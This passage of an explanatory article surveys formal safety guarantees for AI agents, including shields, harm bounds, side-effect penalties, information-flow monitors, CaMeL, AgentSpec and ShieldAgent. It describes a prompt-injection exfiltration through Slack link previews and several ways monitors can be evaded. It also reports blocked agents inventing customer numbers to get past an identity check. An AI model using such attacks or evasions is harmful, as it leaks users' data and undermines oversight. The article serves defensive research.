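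The database agent could use this method if it had two candidate models of its hosting service. In one, deleting a volume leaves its backups intact, and in the other it deletes them too. While both models remain possible, the agent is not allowed to delete the live volume. It can instead create an empty test volume, back it up, delete it and check whether the backup survives. This experiment is safe under both models and eliminates one of them.

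The safety theorem requires one of the initial candidates to be accurate. Suppose both candidates are wrong because the service keeps orphaned backups for a day and then erases them. The test backup is still there a minute after the deletion, so the agent discards the model in which backups vanish, trusts the other one and may delete the live volume.

Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm also does not handle observations that contradict every candidate model. It allows an action if that action is safe under all remaining models, so when none remain, it allows every action. Their theorem excludes this case by assumption, much as the "paradise state" does for the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues. In practice, an empty set of models should trigger a fallback.

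Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control with several candidate models of how strongly the car would respond to commands. The actual response changed between episodes but always matched one of the candidates. Over 1,000 training episodes, the car never violated its safety rule and had 204 fewer crashes than with the 2018 method. In another test, the candidate models allowed a pedestrian either to stay on the pavement or to step into a crossing, so the agent had to drive in a way that was safe in both cases. Designers can list the candidates for a pedestrian at a crossing, but for an unfamiliar website, someone would have to list everything that a button might do.

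### A bound on harm from unproven theories

Discarding contradicted models works if each model clearly permits or forbids an observation. When models give only probabilities, evidence makes them more or less plausible. For this case, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on the risk of an action in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each model, which they call a theory, is a complete account of how the observations arise. It starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data $Z$ arrive.

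The guardrail ranks the theories by their updated probabilities. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. Call the resulting set $I^\alpha$. The guardrail then judges an action $x$ by the most pessimistic theory in the set:

$$P(H \mid Z, \tau^*, x) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(H \mid Z, \tau_i, x).$$

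Here $H$ is the event that harm occurs, $\tau^*$ is the true theory, and $\tau_i$ is the $i$th theory. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the inequality holds at every step and for every action.

The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data. Misleading data can lower that theory's probability for a while, but the chance that it ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. The true theory therefore almost always stays in the set, and when it does, the set's most pessimistic member is at least as pessimistic as the true theory.

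Consider three theories about a delete command:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| backups are independent | 90% | 0.1% |
| backups occasionally fail | 9% | 1% |
| backups vanish with the volume | 1% | 90% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 1.1%. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, all three stay in the set, so the bound is 90%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.05 removes the last theory and lowers the bound to 1%. The choice of $\alpha$ matters far more here than the choice between an average and a maximum.

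Setting $\alpha$ correctly requires knowing how much prior probability the true theory was given. If it started at 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. If it started at one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00000005, and the guardrail must account for a vast number of unlikely disasters. If no theory contained the mechanism, the prior is zero and there is no bound. More data would then favour whichever theory best predicts ordinary events, which for the cleaning robot could be one in which all pouring is harmless.

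Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if the reward exceeds a threshold. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average rewards, giving 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start. The 95% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small $\alpha$ made the guardrail reject almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. A large $\alpha$ led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward.

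Even a guardrail given the true settings often let the machine explode when the limit was a 10% risk per action. The risk accumulates, as it does with probabilistic shields, and can reach 93% over an episode of 25 actions.

Bengio and colleagues also consider faulty records of harm. The theory that an event is harmful predicts the same data as the theory that it is harmful only if someone records it, as long as the records are accurate, so data alone can't show which is correct. But a cautious guardrail keeps both theories, and if one of them treats tampering with the records as harm, the agent can avoid even the first instance of tampering. Developers don't have to define harm formally, but they do need a process that supplies information about it, which the paper leaves to future work.

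Nobody can yet compute the bound for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate it. They say that stopping an agent from finding loopholes in such an estimate is an open problem.

### Penalising side effects

The methods so far need somebody to identify the harm, if only by labelling examples. Another approach is to discourage the agent from changing more than its task requires, whatever the changes are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

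$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The designer compares the real state with the baseline $s'$, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because this is a penalty and not a ban, an agent may still cause side effects to complete its task if the reward is high enough.

The obvious baselines give an agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for every irreversible change, including those that other people make. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent crossing a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In their example, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts the vase back to be smashed, because that is what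 happens in the baseline.

Stepwise inaction avoids both problems by comparing the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Some actions, such as placing a vase on a moving belt, cause harm only later, so the method also predicts how both states would develop if the agent then did nothing.

Relative reachability is the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose for $d$. Write $R(x;y)$ for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, with 1 meaning certainly and 0 meaning never. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

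$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner and colleagues, 2019) introduced, replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary goals. It asks how much an action changes $V_r$, the best score the agent could still achieve on each goal $r$:

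$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

For a small example, suppose a robot has to clear a table that holds a steel cup and two vases. The cup is either on the table or put away, and each vase is either whole or broken, which makes eight states. The auxiliary goals are to have the first vase whole, the second vase whole, and the cup on the table, each worth one point. If delays don't matter, the penalties before weighting are:

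| Action | Can the old state be restored? | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the cup away | yes | 0 | 0 |
| break one vase | no | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| sweep everything off | no | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

A penalty based only on whether the robot can restore the old state would be the same for one broken vase as for two. Both newer measures give the two cases different penalties. Suppose that clearing the table earns 1 point and that doing it carefully loses 0.1 points for the extra time. Using relative reachability with $\beta = 1$, careful clearing scores 0.9 and sweeping scores 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, careful clearing still scores 0.9 but sweeping scores 0.925, so the robot sweeps and breaks both vases.

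Relative reachability also gives a broken vase the same penalty as the loss of a company's records, because each irreversible change to an independent yes-or-no fact halves the number of reachable states. Attainable utility can give the records more weight, but only if the designer chooses goals that depend on them.

The auxiliary goals may not need to be chosen carefully. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals led to cautious, effective behaviour in grid worlds. A random goal has some chance of depending on the vase, so nobody has to tell the agent that vases matter. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, because the formula uses the absolute difference. An agent that gives itself administrator rights is penalised because it can then pursue many goals better than before.

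Both measures still need a way to predict what the agent could do after each action. The agent can learn this by trial and error, but it would have to break some vases to do so. If the robot's representation of the room contains no vases, the states before and after one breaks look the same, so the penalty is zero. The payroll script would incur no penalty for the same reason.

Somebody also has to define what doing nothing means. Halfway through the database migration from the previous section, doing nothing leaves 60,000 customers locked out. If that is the baseline, finishing the migration is a large departure from it, and attainable utility preservation would penalise finishing because it makes more goals achievable. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim a complete solution, and they consider it a bare minimum to avoid the bad incentives described above.

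*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reduces the guesswork in setting the penalty's weight. It extends attainable utility preservation to other kinds of score and adjusts the weight during operation with conformal methods, the statistical techniques that UNISafe uses for its threshold. This yields a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but somebody has to recognise those outcomes when they occur so that the weight can be adjusted.

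### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework with three components. A world model describes the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof or a limit on a probability. A shield for the six-state database is a tiny example of the framework, and the bound of Bengio and colleagues is an attempt at a verifier that works with many uncertain models at once. The dispute is about whether the approach can extend from databases and cruise controls to AI systems that act throughout society.

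Critics object that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the biological modelling some proposals require would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Much human RNA, for instance, has no known function.

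Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, with a conservative over-approximation where feasible. This is a good answer for narrow rules. A designer can guarantee that a robot never mixes two cleaning products by forbidding it to put a second product in the same bucket, which requires no model of chemistry. The answer is much weaker for a rule such as "make nobody ill". The designer would already need to know the biology that the model lacks to tell which effects matter, and an over-approximation that included every possible illness would forbid almost everything.

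A proof can't protect the nurse if the specification doesn't mention rest. Bengio and colleagues suggest writing the specification in ordinary language and having a system keep several formal interpretations, each with a probability, so that it doesn't commit to a wrong one. That would help if a rule about fair rotas were vague, but not if nobody had written a rule about rest. Another option is to limit how much the system raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This requires less of the specification, but brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

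Large neural networks are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them directly. One alternative is to extract an understandable program from the network and verify that instead. The FAR.AI talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that extracted Python code from a network trained to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. There may be no short, exact program for deciding whether an email is misleading, as there is for addition.

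A better reply is that the verifier can check one proposed action at a time, without understanding the whole network. Bengio and colleagues take this approach because, they argue, the safety of a specific answer is easier to verify than the safety of all possible answers. Shields also work this way. Checking single actions makes the verifier's job easier, but the verifier still depends just as much on the world model.

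**Adoption.** Even a workable method might lose out to cheaper systems without guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but considers it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI, and no substitute for other safety work. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as countries do with medicines. A ban would remove the competition, but it wouldn't make the bounds easier to obtain. The comparison with medicines also supports testing more than proof. Regulators rely largely on trials in people because nobody can predict a drug's side effects from a model of the body.

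The objections are strongest when the rule is broad and the relevant mechanisms are unknown. They are much weaker against narrow guarantees for engineered systems, which critics of the wider proposal generally support.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has produced

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which would check its actions as a shield does.

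The programme has since changed direction. Its leaders cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because they had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the capabilities they had meant to fund, as they explain in an interview that ARIA published in November 2025. The £18 million for that phase went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 by its director, Ammann. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

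The tools are meant to let many AI agents build models and proofs together. An AI system would do the hard work of finding a proof, and a small, trusted program would check it. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a correct proof could still leave errors there. The plans also include run-time checks of whether observations still fit the mathematical model, as ModelPlex does for a water tank.

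The cybersecurity work has a precedent in HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. In that project, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and Ammann is betting that AI can change this. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA announces eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

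These are plans and funded projects, not yet results. The May 2026 thesis reports no measurements of the new tools, and ARIA's autumn call for further proposals closes on 31 October 2026. Work on learned world models that a verifier can analyse is also at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision in which an agent learns a predictive model together with a checkable abstraction of it, and cites earlier methods that can measure the error of a learned abstraction.

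Cybersecurity suits formal proof because people wrote the software and the rules it runs by, so a proof can start from exact definitions. Ammann hopes to extend the tools to energy grids, supply chains and medical devices, where the models also have to cover physical processes and human decisions. The programme ends in 2027.

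## Can the environment be restricted until the guarantee holds?

Nobody can compute a shield for the whole web, but a company can restrict what its agent has access to. It can remove tools, limit who receives the agent's messages and forbid certain sequences of actions until a small model covers everything relevant to one rule. A shield can then guarantee that the agent follows that rule, though the restrictions make the agent less useful.

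### A monitor with two states

Suppose an office agent can open web pages, read company files and send email, but private data must not leave the company. The designers label each source as public or private. The monitor records only whether the agent has read anything private since it started.

| Has the agent read private data? | It opens a public source | It opens a private source | It sends a message outside |
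|---|---|---|---|
| no | allowed | allowed, and the answer becomes "yes" | allowed |
| yes | allowed | allowed | blocked |

Private data can get into an outside message only after the agent has read it. Once the agent reads any private data, the monitor permanently records this and blocks every later outside message. The argument holds for any number of web pages, because the monitor doesn't depend on what the pages contain.

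The monitor makes an extreme over-approximation by treating everything the agent writes after reading private data as if it contained that data. For example, an agent that reads the staff calendar in the morning can't order sandwiches in the afternoon, because the monitor treats the order as a leak of the calendar. Restarting the agent with an empty memory resets the monitor, but this is safe only if the agent has left itself no notes in a place labelled public.

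The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If somebody saves the customer list in a public folder, the agent may email it to anyone. The monitor also has to cover every channel, which is hard. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that summarises a document of customer feedback and sends the summary to its own user on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker can write in the feedback form that the summary must include a link to the attacker's site, with the document's contents encoded in the address. Slack opens links automatically to show a preview, so the contents reach the attacker before anybody clicks, even though the agent sent the summary only to its own user. The researchers demonstrated this flaw in two widely used agent systems, whose providers have since fixed it.

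Finer labels block fewer harmless messages. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list the people who may read a document. A text based on several documents gets the intersection of their lists. If Ana and Ben may read one report, and Ben and Carla another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben. With fifty employees, there are $2^{50}$ possible lists, but the monitor stores only the current one, which can shrink at most 50 times.

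### Separating the plan from the data

Labels can also record whether text comes from a trusted source. The monitor can then block all consequential actions once the agent has read a stranger's email, since the email may contain a prompt injection, but this would leave an agent that handles email able to do almost nothing.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the stranger's text away from the model that makes the plan:

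1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this against a policy before each tool call.

If the user asks an agent protected by CaMeL to send Bob the file he requested, a malicious email can change the file name that the agent extracts, but it can't add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger. In the AgentDojo tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without defences.

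Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, hides untrusted text in a similar way, but only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. With suitable policies, it stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Under the same policy checks, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Hiding the text is not enough without these checks. When Costa and colleagues switched them off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES.

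They also define which tasks the separation makes harder. A task is data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it regardless of the data. "Send my manager the latest sales report" roughly qualifies. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" doesn't, because the agent has to read the list to find out which tools it needs, and most open-ended work is like this. FIDES lets an isolated model answer questions about hidden text in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which limits both what an attacker can slip in and what the agent can learn.

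These systems defend against outside attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the usual assumption that the user, the planner's language model and the tools' code are all trusted. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, so labeling untrusted text would not have stopped it.

### Rules for tool calls

Developers can also write many small rules and have a program check them whenever the agent is about to use a tool. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The conditions are short programs that can examine the proposed action and the history. One rule is triggered by a money transfer and asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a verified family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action, or make the language model reconsider.

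One study tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's code did not contain the bug it had been told to write. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. For a simulated household agent, the rules cut hazards in ten categories to zero. The highest rate without the rules was 79%, for breaking and dropping things. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds on average.

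These are good numbers, but Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the code agent's rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks. The scores show that the language can express these risks, but they provide little evidence about risks that nobody has described.

Balunović and colleagues focus on rules that connect two events in the record of a run. An arrow in a rule means that the agent saw one thing before doing another. Their rule against the Slack leak raises an error if the agent has read a Google document and is about to send a Slack message with link previews on. This is the two-state monitor written in a few lines. They give case studies but no success rates. In one, a commercial prompt-injection detector examined five customer comments, flagged a harmless one and missed the malicious one, whereas the rule doesn't need to recognise the attack.

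Writing rules by hand takes time, and most companies already have policy documents. ShieldAgent, which Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from those:

1. GPT-4o extracts individual policies and translates each into temporal logic. One rule from the handbook of the software company GitLab becomes "if the data are confidential and the user is not authorised, do not delete them".
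2. GPT-4o splits vague rules and merges duplicates, and the system groups the rules by the action they restrict.
3. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the matching rules. Language models and other tools decide whether each condition is true, such as whether the data are confidential, and a program checks the logic.
4. A formula combines the results into a verdict.

Some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too much, so training gives each rule $r$ a weight $\theta_r$. The probability of an outcome is proportional to $\exp\big(\sum_r \theta_r\big)$, summed over the rules it obeys, and ShieldAgent allows an action if

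$$P(\text{act}) - P(\text{do not act}) \ge \epsilon.$$

Suppose acting breaks one rule of weight $\theta$, refraining breaks none, and the two probabilities add up to 1. The difference between them is then $-\tanh(\theta/2)$. If $\epsilon$ is −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the action when $\theta$ is 1 (a difference of −0.46) and allows it when $\theta$ is 0.1 (a difference of −0.05). ShieldAgent is not a shield in the usual sense, because it has no model of what actions do and permits some violations by design.

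Chen, Kang and Li tested it on 3,110 recorded runs in six web environments, half of them unsafe. It classified about 91% correctly, compared with about 75% for GPT-4o given the same policies, and it named 90.1% of the violated rules. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. Live use was harder. When ShieldAgent advised a working agent, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site. Half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a policy. (For another test set, AgentHarm, an appendix says that the numbers in its table have been "slightly perturbed", without explaining why, so they are best ignored.)

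### When checking the past is enough

AgentSpec, ShieldAgent and the trace rules all check the proposed action and what came before it, but none computes what could follow. ShieldAgent's tests include a category called "long-term risks", but the example given is a series of failed logins that locks an account, which a rule can catch by counting the failures.

Secrecy can be enforced without foresight. Blocking a message never leaks anything, so until a leak happens, the agent can always stay safe by sending nothing. But when an agent purges a database's only backup, the loss comes later, when the disk fails. A rule can forbid the purge, but only if its author foresaw that danger.

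Foresight also matters when one rule demands an action that another forbids. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent with tools to list events, change an event and send email. When a user books an appointment at a sexual health clinic, the agent moves a conflicting work meeting and tells a colleague why. To find such hazards in advance, they adapt a method from aviation safety. They list everyone the agent affects, ask what each of them could lose, and turn the answers into rules. One rule forbids emails with details that should be kept private from the recipient, and another requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

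They then modelled the tools in Alloy, a program that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but none once rules and confirmation steps were added. It still found runs in which the agent reschedules an event and tells the participants. This search looks ahead, but only before deployment and within a small model. The software that would enforce the rules on a real agent had not yet been built.

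In their example, Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one cautious policy, blocking all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a conflict, and if it then moves a meeting, the other rule requires it to email the attendees. A monitor that checks only the past would allow the move, after which every action would break a rule. A shield would block the move because it leads to that state.

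Someone also has to supply the labels. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to come with labels for what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can trust the labels on its own tools, but somebody would have to certify the labels on tools from an open market. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with one job, because it is hard to say precisely what safety requires of a general-purpose agent.

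### Networks and access policies

Where people have written down exactly what a system does, reachability analysis already works at a very large scale. Amazon's cloud customers control access with policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny actions on resources. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), translates a policy into a formula $P(x)$ that is true when the policy permits request $x$. To check that the policy never permits more than a reference policy $Q$, a logic solver searches for a request that satisfies

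$$P(x) \wedge \neg Q(x).$$

If the solver proves there is none, the result covers every possible request. For example, when $Q$ permits only the company's own accounts, the check shows whether outsiders can read a storage folder. By 2018, Amazon was running Zelkova many millions of times a day, and in 2022 Neha Rungta of Amazon titled her account of the work *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's undecidability proof doesn't apply to Zelkova, because Zelkova analyzes a fixed policy. Undecidability becomes a problem again if an agent can edit policies, but a check can compare each proposed version with a fixed limit and reject any that permits more. As long as every edit goes through this check, the agent's permissions never exceed the limit, however many edits it makes.

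A query of this kind would have been useful at PocketOS, because it could have shown whether Crane's token had permission to delete volumes. It would not have shown that the backups would be deleted too, because that is an effect of the deletion rather than a permission.

Networks have equally exact rules. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats the header of a data packet as a string of bits. A pattern such as 1x0x, where x can be either bit, stands for four headers. Every router and firewall turns patterns into other patterns or drops them. The paper's program starts with all possible headers at one machine, follows them along every path, and reports which could arrive at another. On Stanford University's backbone network, it took 13 seconds to check whether one part could reach another and under ten minutes to find all the routing loops. It can also show that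 two groups of machines are isolated from each other.

Both analyses cover everything the agent could do rather than predicting what it will do, so their results remain valid when the company replaces the language model or an attacker takes control of it.

Some agents are simple enough for such an analysis because the developer fixes their workflow in advance as a graph of steps and allowed transitions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports on AgentProof, which checks graphs of up to 5,000 steps in under a second. It found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy that required human approval. This kind of check doesn't work for an agent that makes up its steps as it runs, because that agent has no such graph.

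### Tools that reopen the environment

Adding a single tool can undo all these restrictions. A command shell, for example, can copy files, open connections and run programs that the agent has just written. One AgentSpec rule flags code that fetches content from an unapproved website and outputs it. The rule inspects the source code, and Wang, Poskitt and Sun call it an initial safeguard that data-flow analysis could improve. But a program can assemble a web address from fragments while it runs, and by Rice's theorem no checker can correctly decide what every program will do.

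It's safer to leave the shell unrestricted and isolate it. The company can run it on a machine with no route to outside networks, under an account whose permissions Zelkova has checked. A network verifier can confirm that no route exists. The agent can then write any program, but it can't install packages or look up documentation online, which coding agents routinely do.

If the agent has a browser, the table for the two-state monitor does not prevent leaks. It allows the agent to open public pages after reading private data, but opening a page sends a request to the page's owner, and the address can contain the secret, as in the Slack attack. A search term can also reveal it. To keep the guarantee, the monitor has to block outside pages too, except for a list of approved sites. An agent could then no longer read a customer's file and research the customer's problem online.

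If an agent can send email, its environment includes the people it writes to. An agent that isn't allowed to change a supplier's bank details can ask a colleague who is, and the colleague may make the change, even though the model of the agent's tools doesn't include that action.

### Errors in the rules

A monitor enforces whatever rules it is given, including mistaken ones. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had o1 write rules from a few examples and tested them on new cases. The rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the system files named in the examples. For household tasks, one rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant, and another missed the hazard of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. The paper reports that the household rules stopped 95.56% of hazards, but it also gives 95.56% as their precision and 70.96% as their recall, so the share stopped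 could be either figure. In driving, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One rule limited the car's speed in fog, but only in the fast lane.

People make such mistakes too. Balunović and colleagues print a rule meant to stop an agent that has read personal data from emailing anyone except the document's owner. The last condition should test whether the recipient and the owner differ, but it tests whether they are the same, so the rule blocks emails to the owner and allows emails to everyone else. This is probably a slip, but a formal guarantee would hold for the rule as printed.

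Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the planning problems that GPT-4o translated into a formal language were well-formed, but only 24.8% kept the meaning of the original text. The best specially trained model kept the meaning in 34.2% of cases. These figures may not apply to current models or to safety rules, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and describing a planning problem differs from writing a safety rule. For translation into temporal logic, the language of ShieldAgent's rules, the review reports accuracy between 44.4% and 86.1%, depending on how the tool resolves ambiguity. Even at the top figure, about one rule in seven would be wrong, and the checker would not detect the error.

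A person can read through ten rules before deployment. ShieldAgent's benchmark has 1,080, which at five minutes each would take 90 hours.

### Guarantees for whole tasks

Dantas and colleagues claim that no existing system gives formally grounded, task-level safety guarantees for agents' plans. Their review is a useful overview of the field, but it has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and when the team later repeated the search as a check, they found eleven relevant papers that the review lacked, including ShieldAgent. They also report ProbGuard's completion rate as 80.4%, but that figure is the share of the original completions that ProbGuard kept. They grade seven of the field's nine main findings at the lowest level of certainty.

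One of those seven is the most worrying result in the review. In a study of simulated customer-service tasks with two open-weight models, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". Blocked agents invented customer numbers to get past the identity check, failed, and tried again. The loss may be due more to blocking actions without offering an alternative than to monitoring in general. Agent-C makes the language model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and usefulness from 66.1% to 70.6%.

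The claim holds if a guarantee has to include completing the task, which is how the review measures success, but it is too strong for safety alone. The two-state monitor checks one action at a time, but its guarantee covers the whole run, because a run leaks nothing if none of its steps do. CaMeL and FIDES, which enforce their policies in the same way, are not among the 38 studies. Neither can guarantee that the agent completes its task, since an agent that does nothing also obeys the policy.
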